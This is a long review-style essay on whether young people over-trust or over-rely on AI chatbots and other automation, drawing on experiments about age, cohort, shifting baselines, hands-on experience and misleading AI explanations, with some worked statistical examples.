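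The fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. In some conditions, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. A participant who believed the AI was right six times in ten would expect to gain 2 cents per question by copying it. That belief was badly mistaken for these questions, but it may have been a fair guess from past experience with chatbots.

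The participants' confidence is better evidence of over-trust. In the experiment that measured it, people with AI and no money at stake rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, but got only 10% of answers right. Those without AI rated theirs at 30 and got 28% right. Expecting an AI to be fairly good at film trivia might justify copying its answers, but it is harder to justify being three-quarters sure of a detail such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The share of correct answers was 18 percentage points lower with AI, so the wrong advice also led people to miss some questions they would otherwise have got right.

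Money made participants somewhat more cautious. In one experiment that reminded people of the payment before every question, those with money at stake asked the AI for help 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and answered correctly 16% of the time instead of 11%.

These two sets of experiments make it hard to treat the figures for students and schoolgirls as evidence of a weakness particular to young people. Adults who chose to open a chatbot followed most of its wrong answers. However, the adults' 79.8% and the girls' 59% are not comparable. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the intuitive wrong answer to the puzzle, and their figure covers only people who had asked for help. Solyst and colleagues showed every girl every answer, and the girls had nothing to gain by accepting one. Marcoccia and colleagues did not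 report results by age either.

### The same task at different ages

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports an experiment in which adults made a decision, saw an AI's advice and could then change their minds. The likelihood of relying on the advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age. If the trend is linear, a 20-year-old would be about 14 points more likely to rely on the advice than a 60-year-old. This supports the idea that young people rely on AI more, but the figure is for reliance in general, not over-reliance.

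In a Japanese experiment, by contrast, older adults tended to reverse their moral judgments more often than students after ChatGPT argued against those judgments. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave two dilemmas to 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants judged whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. About a third of participants reversed their judgment in each dilemma after reading ChatGPT's counterargument.

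Tamura and colleagues measured behavior, which is closer to reliance than to trust. Neither dilemma has a correct answer, so a person who changed her mind may have heard a good argument. Older participants who scored lower on cognitive tests were more likely to change their minds on the footbridge dilemma, which suggests that some of them found the argument hard to answer. Nobody heard the same argument from a human, so the experiment cannot show whether older people defer to machines in particular or to anyone who disagrees with them.

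Older adults also do worse than younger adults in much of the earlier research on automation. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) cites several experiments in which older adults trusted imperfect automation too much and relied on it too heavily. One possible reason is weaker working memory, the capacity to hold several pieces of information in mind at once. People need it to notice that an aid has failed, remember its earlier failures and think of something else to do. These results are hard to explain if over-reliance comes only from never having done a task by hand, because people in their seventies have usually done more by hand than people in their twenties.

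Most other comparisons asked people how much they trusted a system. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (2022), elderly pedestrians rated their trust in the signals that automated vehicles display to pedestrians at 5.17 on average, compared with 4.29 among younger pedestrians. In the largest comparison, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues showed 1,485 American adults 20 ready-made questions about cooking, careers, travel, illnesses and medicines, with answers from a simulated chatbot. Participants rated each answer for accuracy and risk, and said whether they would check it with another source. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the system was.

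The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, rated the answers as less accurate and the system as less trustworthy than the older groups did, whose members were as old as 77. Matching the age bands to birth years suggests that the data date from around 2023, when many people had little experience of chatbots. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions, so a young person who rated an answer poorly might still have used it when in a hurry.

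Cohn and colleagues also summarise earlier comparisons, which disagree with one another.

| System | Younger group | Older group | Who trusted it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | 13–24 | 40–60 | Younger |
| Chatbots storing personal data | 18–34 | 45 and over | Younger |
| Customer-service chatbot | 17–28 | 29–39 | Older |
| Automation described in scenarios | Average 19 | Average 71 | Older |
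| Virtual assistant showing emotion | Average 24 | Average 66 | Older |
| Virtual clinician | Average 18 | Average 72 | Older |
| Self-driving cars in scenarios | 18–51 | 65–87 | No overall difference |

Only the voice-assistant study included teenagers under 17, and its younger group was more trusting than the older one. But that group included people up to age 24, and trusting Alexa is different from accepting a chatbot's essay. In the self-driving study, the younger group lowered its trust more than the older one when the car was unreliable. If the same is true of chatbots, younger people's trust would follow a system's performance more closely than older people's, even where the two groups' average trust is the same.

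None of these comparisons measured how often teenagers and adults followed the same wrong answers from a chatbot. The closest was a word game that Flanagan and colleagues played with children and adults, in which the children aged 6 and 7 gave up on an inaccurate partner faster than the adults did. Among adults, the evidence that older people trust machines more is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the reverse. But it comes mostly from people over 65, so it is little help in judging whether a fifteen-year-old is more trusting than a forty-five-year-old.

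### Sentiment, stated trust and checking

Young people don't appear trusting in surveys of their feelings about AI either. A 2026 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation found that the share of Americans aged 14 to 29 who felt excited about AI had fallen to 22%. If young people copied chatbots' answers out of enthusiasm, this fall should have made them more careful.

How excited people are about AI may have little to do with whether they expect a particular answer to be right. A student might dread AI because she thinks it will take the job she is training for. That fear depends on believing that AI is good at the job, so she could also be too confident in chatbots. Another student might enjoy using a chatbot for jokes and stories but never trust it to get a date right. Asking both students how excited they are would give the wrong idea of which of them checks its answers more.

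Stated trust is a more relevant measure, but it is still a poor guide to what people do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), the correlation between people's rated trust in an automated adviser and how often they complied with its advice was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only a fifth (0.45²) of the differences in compliance. Trust in AI predicted who followed wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but it did not predict who changed their minds in Tamura's. The older and younger participants in Tamura's experiment also reported similar trust in AI, although the older ones tended to give way more.

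Older adults' attitudes towards automation also conflict with their behaviour. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* contrasts the laboratory experiments, in which older people relied too heavily on automation, with opinion surveys, in which they viewed self-driving cars more negatively than younger people did. A person can dislike the idea of a machine driving and still fail to notice a machine's mistakes when using one.

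Surveys that ask people whether they check answers have their own problems. Cohn and colleagues summarise a survey in which teachers were more likely than college-age students to say they would verify information from generative AI, while students reported using it more often. Checking facts is part of a teacher's job, so the difference may come from occupation instead of age. Students may also check less during homework than they say they would, because checking takes time.

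Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants always checked and others never did. Participants' existing opinions of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, predicted checking better than the answers did.

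People who checked by consulting another AI tended to be more accurate, but people who checked with ordinary web search did not. A survey would count a teenager as careful if she opened three web pages, even if she still kept the wrong answer. To find out whether young people over-rely on chatbots, researchers have to record the final answer as well as the search.

### Separating age, birth year and use

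If a study found that teenagers follow more wrong answers than adults, there would be at least three possible explanations. Teenagers might become more careful as they grow up, which is an effect of age. People born later might stay more reliant all their lives because they grew up with chatbots, which is a cohort effect. Or teenagers might use chatbots more, and anyone who used them as much might behave the same way.

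A single survey cannot separate age from birth year, because each fixes the other. Suppose a person's over-reliance rate depends on both in a simple way:

rate = k + a × age + b × birth year

Here k is a constant, a is the effect of being a year older, and b is the effect of being born a year later. In a survey carried out in 2026, a person's birth year is 2026 minus her age, give or take a birthday. Substituting this gives

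rate = (k + 2026b) + (a − b) × age

The survey can measure only the difference a − b, where a is the change in reliance with each year of aging and b is the change with each later year of birth. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, reliance was 0.36 points lower for each additional year of age. This could mean that people rely less on AI as they get older (a = −0.36, b = 0), or equally that aging has no effect and each later year of birth adds 0.36 points (a = 0, b = 0.36). Today's 20-year-olds will become less reliant by 60 only if the first explanation is true. A larger sample would not help, because age would still determine birth year for everyone in it.

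The effect of age is also hard to separate from the effect of prior use. In Tamura's experiment, 84% of the younger group had used a large language model, compared with 12% of the older group. Comparing users with non-users within each age group would therefore depend on about nine young people who had never used one and about nine older people who had. Even with thousands of participants, the comparison would be flawed, since some people may have become heavy users because they already trusted chatbots.

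Researchers could make progress by testing people of several ages and repeating the test a few years later. The table gives invented over-reliance rates for such a study.

| Age when tested | Tested in 2026 | Tested in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55% (born 2012) | 65% (born 2016) |
| 18 | 50% (born 2008) | 60% (born 2012) |
| 42 | 40% (born 1984) | 45% (born 1988) |

The 2030 column suggests that teenagers do not grow out of over-reliance, even though the 2026 rate falls from 55% at age 14 to 50% at age 18. The 42-year-olds in both years grew up without chatbots, so the five-point rise among them probably reflects something that changed between 2026 and 2030, such as people getting used to more accurate systems. The rate among 18-year-olds rose by ten points. Five of these match the change among the adults, and the other five would come from being born in 2012 instead of 2008. People born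 in 2012 were about ten when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while those born in 2008 were about fourteen.

The children born in 2012 were tested at 14 and 18. Their rate rose from 55% to 60%, the same change as among the adults, so growing up made no difference in this example. This conclusion depends on the assumption that whatever changed between 2026 and 2030 affected all ages equally. That would be false if, say, schools adopted chatbots much faster than workplaces did. A third test would help to show whether the assumption holds, but some assumption would still be needed however many times the test was repeated, because age always equals the year of the test minus the year of birth.

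The test would have to stay the same. Using stored chatbot answers, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, would prevent a better chatbot in 2030 from changing the result. The stored answers should include both right and wrong ones, so that the test can also detect under-reliance. A separate group at each age should answer without the chatbot, to account for differences in knowledge.

To separate the effect of chatbot use from that of age, researchers would have to control how much people use chatbots. At each age, they could randomly assign half the participants to use a chatbot for a term's homework or office work and the other half to do the same work without one, then give everyone the same test of over-reliance. Random assignment would prevent more trusting people from choosing heavier use. If a term of use raised over-reliance by the same amount at 14 and at 42, teenagers' greater use could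 explain at least part of the gap between them and adults. But a term without a chatbot would not undo years of using one, so the experiment would work best with people who had barely started.

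## The argument from missing experience of oversight

If a term of homework with a chatbot made fourteen-year-olds more reliant on it, researchers would still have to explain why. One possible explanation is that they have too little to compare the chatbot with. A girl who has used one for every essay doesn't know how well she would have written without it. If no teacher has ever gone through its answers and marked the mistakes, she doesn't know how many there were either. In numbered steps, the argument is:

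1. Judging how far a system deserves trust requires something to compare it with.
2. That comparison comes mainly from first-hand experience.
3. Many young users lack this experience.
4. People who lack it err towards trust.

If all four premises are true, many young users over-trust automated systems. The argument concerns three kinds of experience, together called baseline experience: doing the task unaided, seeing a system fail, and encountering explanations or human checks. The third is experience of oversight in the strict sense, meaning people who check, correct or overrule a machine and whom users can appeal to.

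This argument is reconstructed from several writers who each make part of it, and nobody appears to have published it in this form. David Berry's *Generation Vector* comes closest, saying that people born after about 2007 "lack the comparative experience" to see AI's help as help, and not simply as the way things are. Berry separates tedious work, such as formatting citations by hand, from difficulty that builds skill, such as struggling to put a half-formed thought into words. In his view, young people have "no baseline" for noticing what they have lost if AI has always removed both for them.

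This covers the first three premises, but Berry does not show that young people think AI is more accurate than it is. Some of the teenagers he quotes are wary of it. Craig, 18, says most of his peers know they shouldn't trust it completely, and Paul, 16, would keep it away from younger children because it makes things up. Craig also feels that his friends let it think for them, so they may over-rely on it without over-trusting it. These remarks come from a handful of teenagers, who were probably not the best people to ask, because someone born in 2007 was about fifteen when OpenAI released ChatGPT and had already written plenty of essays without it. Premise 3 is more plausible for a child starting school now. Its plausibility also depends on the task, since a sixteen-year-old may have years of practice at writing alone but may never have found her way across a city without a phone.

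Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about doctors in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*. They suggest that AI may pose a greater risk to newly trained physicians, who never did the work before automation, and that less experienced clinicians may accept its decisions without question. Their article is an opinion piece with no new data, and it concerns adults. A forty-year-old who retrained as a doctor would also lack experience of the work before automation, just as a younger new doctor would. On this view, young people are more prone to over-trust only because they are beginners at more things.

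In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Adam Stein argues that people with no independent standard to check an answer against judge it by how well it reads. This supports premise 1 and gives a reason to believe premise 4, though Stein applies it to users of all ages. The article is also an opinion piece, and its byline credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM alongside Stein.

### Judging one thing on its own

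Experiments on how people value goods support Premise 1. Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so they have little effect when people see only one option but can determine which one people prefer when they see two side by side.

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) reports an experiment in which 202 college students said how much they would pay for a CD changer, a player that holds several discs. One model held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Some saw both models and others saw only one. Some also learned that ratings for most models on the market ran from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). The average prices in the table come from a later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint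 and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

| What the students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | $228 | $204 |
| One model | $212 | $256 |
| Both models, and the range | $222 | $186 |
| One model, and the range | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one model and did not know the range of distortion ratings offered more for the model with worse sound. They could tell that its capacity of 20 discs was large, but not whether its distortion rating of 0.01% was good or bad. Students who saw both models, or who saw only one but knew the range, offered more for the model with better sound.

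Readers can also easily judge some qualities of a chatbot's answer on its own, such as clear headings, but accuracy is often hard to judge without a second source. A student who reads only a chatbot's account of the Thirty Years' War may be impressed by the headings, and may not notice a wrong date until they compare the account with a textbook's. The girls who accepted ChatGPT's Google Docs instructions because it had numbered the steps seem to have judged the instructions by their presentation.

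However, Hsee's students knew the distortion rating and lacked only a way to tell whether it was good. A student using a chatbot usually doesn't know how often it is wrong. To find out, she has to check its answers against a more reliable source. To decide whether its error rate is acceptable, she needs to know how often she, a classmate or a textbook would be wrong. Over-trust depends on whether she knows the error rate, but Hsee's experiments concern only how people judge a number they already know. A student who knows that a chatbot gets 80% of dates right is well calibrated, even if she doesn't know whether 80% is good.

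### Shifting baselines

The idea that a whole generation can lack a comparison without realising it comes largely from ecology. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome, the tendency of researchers to judge fish stocks against what was normal when they began their careers. Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes shrinks by 20% during each of three scientists' successive careers. Each scientist records a loss of 20%, but the stock has fallen by nearly half, to about 51,000 tonnes.

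The psychologist Peter Kahn found something similar in children. In a study published in 1995, he and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 Black children in the first, third and fifth grades in inner-city Houston. Kahn recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* (2015) that two-thirds of the children said they knew about air and water pollution, but only one-third thought Houston had any, even though on many days they could have smelled the oil refineries. He attributes this to their having little experience of cleaner places. By 2002, in *Children's Affiliations with Nature*, he was calling the problem environmental generational amnesia, in which each generation takes the natural world of its childhood as normal, however damaged it already is.

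Another possible explanation for the Houston result is that the children had learned about pollution from lessons about other places and nobody had told them about pollution in their own city. Interviews with children who had moved to Houston from somewhere cleaner would have helped show whether first-hand comparison made the difference. Kahn himself, in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature* (2026), calls the body of research on generational amnesia modest but its findings consistent.

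A shifted baseline is easier to suspect than to demonstrate. In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed that a study must show that the environment has changed and that the changes people perceive are consistent with the records. If both are true and perceptions differ by age or experience, generational amnesia may be the reason. They also described personal amnesia, in which people forget past conditions they saw themselves.

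*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term changes in ten bird species, then compared the answers with historical data. Younger people were generally worse at recognising the changes, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), but knowledge and personal experience of nature helped to close the gap.

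A similar study of automated systems would start with records of how people dealt with them in the past. Schools might have figures for how many essays teachers and programs each marked in 2015, and companies might have figures for how often customers could reach a person. Researchers could then ask people of different ages how common these things used to be. If thirty-year-olds' answers matched the records but fifteen-year-olds assumed that programs had always marked most essays, the baseline would have shifted. Berry and Monteith and colleagues offer no such evidence.

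Even that result would not establish over-trust, because a fifteen-year-old may find it normal for a program to mark her essay and still think it marks badly. Fisheries also differ from chatbots. Fish stocks were declining, so an older scientist's memory was a good guide to what the sea had lost, but someone who formed her opinion of chatbots from an early, unreliable one may trust today's chatbots too little. The newcomer's baseline could then be more accurate.

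Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan also apply Pauly's idea to privacy in *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (2024), which also appeared as *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*. They start from the news that Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools, which it could do because it monitored its users. Some people objected to calling this "spying", arguing that everyone expects a cloud company to monitor its service. Schneier and Raghavan reply that people expect it only because their baseline has moved. Software once ran on a person's own computer without sending data to anyone, whereas a chatbot sends every question to a company that may use it to improve the product or sell advertising. They add that American courts protect privacy where people have a reasonable expectation of it, so legal protection may weaken as expectations fall.

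The essay contains no data on how expectations differ by age. *Tall tales, tamed truth* (2010), a column in the student newspaper *The Tech*, had already used Pauly's idea to explain why the columnist's generation worried less than its parents about putting personal details online. But people can get used to losing their privacy and still mind losing it. *Secrets and Likes* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2020) reviewed research on privacy and concluded that consumers do care about it and take many steps to protect it. Similarly, a teenager may never expect a machine to give reasons or a company to let her appeal, and still not believe what the machine says. Shifting baselines may explain why young people don't ask for oversight, but premise 4 needs separate support.

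### How a careful user can over-trust

Premise 4 can sound like an accusation of gullibility. But a user can reason carefully and still over-trust a system if she fails to notice its errors. Suppose an AI answers 50 questions and gets 10 of them wrong, so that its reliability is 80%. Before seeing any answers, a student considers every level of reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely, an assumption statisticians call a uniform prior. She then revises her estimate using the standard rules of probability, counting an answer as right unless she notices an error. If she has seen n answers and noticed k errors,

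estimated reliability = (n − k + 1) / (n + 2)

This estimate is the share of answers that seemed right to her, after adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. The table shows it for students who notice different numbers of errors in the same 50 answers.

| Errors noticed, of 10 | Calculation | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51/52 | 98% |
| 6 | 45/52 | 87% |
| 10 | 41/52 | 79% |

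All three students start with the same open mind and do the same arithmetic, but the one who notices no errors overestimates the AI by 18 percentage points, while the one who notices six overestimates it by 7.

Using the AI for longer does not help. If the first student sees 500 answers, 100 of them wrong, and still notices no errors, her estimate rises to 501/502, or 99.8%. A student who notices 60 of the 100 errors ends up at 441/502, or 88%, and will stay near that figure as long as she keeps missing four errors in ten. If nothing reveals a chatbot's mistakes, heavy use makes people more confident without making them better informed.

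These students make the questionable assumption that they would have noticed any error. If the first student knew that she couldn't recognise errors at all, she would learn nothing from 50 answers without a noticed error. Her estimate would stay at 50%, and she would trust the AI too little. If the second student knew that she catches six errors in ten, she would infer that the six she noticed were part of about ten, and would estimate the reliability at 78%. Over-trust in this example therefore comes from ignorance of both the AI's errors and the user's own ability to spot them.

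Whether it is reasonable to take the absence of obvious mistakes as a sign of accuracy depends on the student. If no one has ever pointed out an error that she overlooked, she has little reason to think that she overlooks them. But a student who knows that she has never studied chemistry has good reason to doubt that she would spot a mistake in a chemistry answer. If she still treats it as accurate because she sees no obvious mistakes, she is being careless as well as inexperienced.

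### Comparisons learned from other people

Hsee's CD changer experiment supports premise 1 but counts against premise 2, that the comparison comes mainly from first-hand experience. One sentence about the range of distortion ratings was enough to put the model with better sound ahead, without students having to listen to several machines. The students still felt unsure. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they rated their grasp of how good the distortion figure was at 2.53 on average, compared with 1.98 among students who did not know the range. A teacher could similarly tell a class that a chatbot gets one history date in five wrong.

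Whole professions learn this way too. Schneier and Raghavan point out that fisheries scientists now work out what a healthy marine ecosystem would look like and base catch limits on that, rather than relying on comparisons between one decade and the last. A young scientist therefore does not need to remember the sea as it was in 1950.

Kahn is less hopeful than Pauly about correcting generational amnesia. He argues that Pauly's account assumes historical records can fix people's mistaken sense of what is normal, but that this sense is much harder to change when it forms in early childhood. If this were also true of machines, a lesson on chatbot errors at sixteen might come too late. But a belief about how often a chatbot is wrong is quite different from a feeling for what a healthy forest looks like, and a pupil might revise that belief after one bad mark caused by a chatbot's error.

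A better defence of premise 2 is that the information people get from others is usually too vague. Telling users that a chatbot can make mistakes is rather like telling shoppers that lower distortion is better, which is true but doesn't help them judge a particular figure. Skitka's students had been warned about their aid in the flight task but still followed most of its wrong directions. Even if a pupil knew a chatbot's exact error rate, she would not know which of its answers were wrong. Someone else can give her a good estimate of a system's reliability, but to spot a particular mistake she usually needs some skill of her own or a source to check against.

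### Distrust and indifference

People who have nothing to compare a system with might distrust it, or have no opinion about it. In an experiment with 294 college students, Hsee and colleagues tested how people judge something when they have nothing to compare it with. Each student rated the potential of Jane, an applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam abroad, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Students saw different scores and had different information about the exam. The table shows Jane's average rating.

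| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students with no information about the exam rated Jane near the middle of the scale whatever her score. They were too generous when she had the worst possible score (5.1, compared with 3.0 from students who knew the range) and too harsh when she had the best (5.8, compared with 8.3). If people judge chatbots in the same way, those with nothing to compare a chatbot to will over-trust bad ones and under-trust good ones. Premise 4 would then be false as a general claim about inexperienced people.

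Jane's raters saw one number and gave one rating, however, whereas a student may use a chatbot every day. In the estimation example, a student who has not yet seen any answers puts the AI's reliability at 50%, a neutral estimate like the ratings of Jane. After three answers in which she notices no error, her estimate is 4/5, or 80%, which happens to be correct. If she still notices no errors, she over-trusts the AI from the fourth answer on. In this example, repeated use without noticing errors turns ignorance into over-trust. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for people who use a system regularly than for people who have barely tried it. It also requires the system's errors to be easy to miss. Errors in a fluent paragraph often are, but a driver will seldom miss the error when a satnav gives directions into a lake.

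The evidence on young people's stated trust does not fit premise 4 very well. In the survey by Cohn and colleagues, the youngest adults rated a simulated chatbot as less trustworthy than older adults did, and some of the teenagers Berry quotes are wary too. A defender of the argument could say that such people distrust AI in general but believe the particular answers it gives them. Craig's friends, who let AI do their thinking, may be examples. But they may instead know that an answer could be wrong and not care, in which case they over-rely on AI out of indifference, and giving them more to compare the chatbot with would do little good. To distinguish trust from indifference, researchers would have to ask users how likely they think each answer is to be right and record whether they follow it.

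### Older users' missing experience

A sixty-year-old who opened a chatbot for the first time last month has seen very few of its failures. Few of the older people in Tamura's experiment had ever used a large language model, but most of the younger people had. If experience of AI were all that mattered, older people should over-trust it more than teenagers do.

One reply is that older people have different kinds of experience from younger people. Many have written letters, added up bills and argued with a clerk who could reverse a decision. A retired bookkeeper might see at once that a chatbot's total is wrong but not know that chatbots invent references. Her grandson may have learned this by relying on a chatbot that did so. Neither is more experienced overall, and which of them over-trusts a chatbot could depend on what they ask it.

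This reply keeps the argument but makes it less about youth. It also does not explain why older adults relied too heavily on imperfect automation in several earlier experiments. Experience can also fade, so even thirty years of reading applications may not protect a hiring manager for long after she stops. Stein describes a hiring manager who lets an AI rank job applicants, reads fewer applications herself, and gradually becomes less certain what a strong candidate looks like.

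Researchers could separate the effects of experience and age by comparing people of the same age who differ in experience. If sixteen-year-olds who can program accepted less of a chatbot's faulty code than those who can't, and forty-year-old beginners accepted as much as sixteen-year-old beginners, this would support the idea that experience matters more than youth. People who choose to learn programming may already be more careful, so it would be better to assign programming lessons at random.

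### Three kinds of experience

The argument groups together three kinds of missing experience, though each kind of experience lets a user make a different comparison. Someone who has learned to do a task unaided can judge individual answers. A student who can solve equations, for example, may put the chatbot's x = 6 back into the equation and find that it doesn't work. In the estimation example, this kind of practice might raise the number of errors she notices from none to six. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had different amounts of this practice, and the most experienced were more likely to resist a wrong reading.

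Seeing a system fail shows a user that it makes mistakes, and perhaps how often, but does not necessarily help her recognise the next one. Suppose a teacher goes through 50 of an AI's answers with a student and points out the 10 errors. The student then uses the AI for another 50 answers and notices no errors. If she counts all 100 answers together, her estimate of the AI's accuracy is 91/102, or 89%, compared with 98% for a student who saw only 50 answers and noticed no errors. Once she has seen 500 answers on her own without noticing an error, her estimate would be 541/552, also 98%. The lesson's effect would last longer if it also taught her that she misses errors.

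An explanation can give a user something to check even if she could not have produced the answer herself. It can also mislead her, as when a girl accepted ChatGPT's answer because the working looked normal. A human check can reveal errors that the user would never have found. If a teacher marks 10 of the AI's answers at random and finds two errors, a student who uses only those 10 will estimate its accuracy at 9/12, or 75%, which is much closer to the truth than the 98% she would reach from 50 unmarked answers. People who have received reasons for a decision, or had one overturned on appeal, may expect the same from a machine. Shifting baselines matter most for this expectation, which could survive in someone who has no idea how accurate the machine is.

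Because the comparisons differ, evidence about one kind of experience does not show the effect of another. To test practice at the task, researchers could teach half of a group to solve equations by hand, then give everyone the same chatbot with the same planted errors. To test experience of failure, they could let some participants see the chatbot make obvious mistakes beforehand and others see it make none. To test experience of explanations or human checks, they could first give some participants a version that explains its answers, or one whose answers a teacher corrects, and give others a version with neither. In each case, they would compare how many planted errors each group later followed and how reliable each group thought the chatbot was. The effects could differ in direction as well as size. For example, a student who learns to solve equations by hand also sees how often she gets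 them wrong, and might trust the chatbot more as a result.

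## Having learned the task without the machine

Long before chatbots existed, engineers worried about operators who had never done the job by hand. By the early 1980s, computers were taking over the controls of power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, while people stayed on to watch the automatic system and step in if it failed. The first of these operators had run the plant by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reported some concern that automated plants were relying on skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

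Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that people come to understand a process only by using their knowledge and seeing whether it worked. Trainees who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it. A pupil who has read how to solve equations but has always let a chatbot solve them is in a similar position.

Experienced operators were at risk too. Skills fade with disuse, so an expert who had spent years watching a computer run the plant might be a beginner again when the computer failed. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take the controls for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator.

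She also doubted that skill was enough to catch a machine's errors. She noted that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Companies also often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator then cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. A student whose chatbot is better at maths has the same difficulty, except where the student can test an answer without producing it, for example by putting 5 back into the equation.

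A year before Bainbridge wrote, two other researchers compared, on a small scale, operators who had worked by hand with operators who had not. Bainbridge did not make this comparison.

### Steering before watching

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), Kessel and Wickens tested whether people watching a system notice its failures better if they have previously controlled it. Their conference paper *The Internal Model* appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The participants were 18 male university students, and the task was to keep a cursor on a target that wandered across a screen. Some steered the cursor with a joystick, while others watched a simulated autopilot steer it.

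About five times in each 150-second trial, the cursor began to respond differently to the controls, which made it harder to keep on target. The students had to press a trigger as soon as they noticed the change. Each student took part for six days, in one of three groups.

| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering first | Steered | Watched |
| Watching first | Watched | Steered |
| Watching only | Watched | Watched |

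Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed in one score:

score = 10 × accuracy − seconds taken to respond

Accuracy, which took false alarms into account, ranged from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A student who guessed and took five seconds would score 0, and one who noticed every failure instantly would score 10.

On the first three days, students who steered noticed failures faster and more accurately than students who watched, partly because they could feel the change through the joystick. When the students who had steered switched to watching, they could no longer feel the change, but they still did better than students who were watching for the first time and had never steered. Familiarity with the equipment is unlikely to explain this, because the group that only watched gained nothing measurable in the second half from having watched in the first.

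With only six students in each group, the difference barely reached statistical significance, and the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to about twice what Kessel and Wickens measured. They concluded that students who had steered relied on different visual cues when they watched. Steering seems to have taught them what a failure looks like. Watching helped students much less with steering, giving them only a small head start that had disappeared by the second day.

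This supports the idea that doing a task by hand makes a machine's errors easier to recognise. But these students expected a failure every half minute and had been told to look for it. A student whose chatbot has been right all week may not check its answers, and so may miss errors she would have been able to recognise.

Gawron (2019) reviewed this field in *Is Something Wrong?* and called its findings sparse and contradictory. In a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft while controlling all, some or none of its movement by hand. The only failures they missed were in the part they were controlling by hand. Gawron cites Rouse's suggestion that controlling a system provides clues to its failures but also takes up attention. This could reconcile the two results, because flying a landing takes much more attention than following a target on a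 screen. Ephrath and Curry's experiment can't show much about the effect of earlier practice, because all the pilots had presumably learned to fly by hand.

Gawron also describes a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people watched for engine malfunctions while doing two other tasks. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they managed the engines by hand, but less than 40% when an automated system managed them. Pilots detected less than 60%. If the pilots' figure also refers to the automated system, their experience helped, but they still missed more than 40% of the malfunctions.

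### Medical students who could not yet answer the questions

Noticing that a well-written explanation is wrong is quite different from noticing that a cursor has become harder to control. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements could spot wrong explanations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The researchers randomly assigned 37 to work without explanations, 37 to receive correct AI-generated explanations, and 37 to receive misleading ones.

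The misleading explanations were plausible and often drew a false conclusion from accurate premises. Each supported a particular wrong option. The table shows how often students in each group chose that option, calculated from the percentages in Solan's *Study* (2026), a news report on the trial.

| Explanations | Correct answer | Wrong answer promoted by the misleading explanation | Another wrong answer |
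|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Correct | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| Misleading | 9% | 64% | 27% |

Misleading explanations cut students' accuracy by more than half, while correct ones made no significant difference. Without explanations, students chose the wrong answer that the misleading explanations promoted almost exactly as often as the right one, so they had very little knowledge to help them resist it. They were in much the same position as the ten-year-old who meets an equation without having learned how to check a solution.

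The students followed the misleading explanations 64% of the time, but this overstates how much the explanations reduced their accuracy. They chose the promoted answer 44 percentage points more often than students who had no explanations. Of those 44 points, 12 came from correct answers and 32 from other wrong answers, so the explanations mostly replaced one mistake with another.

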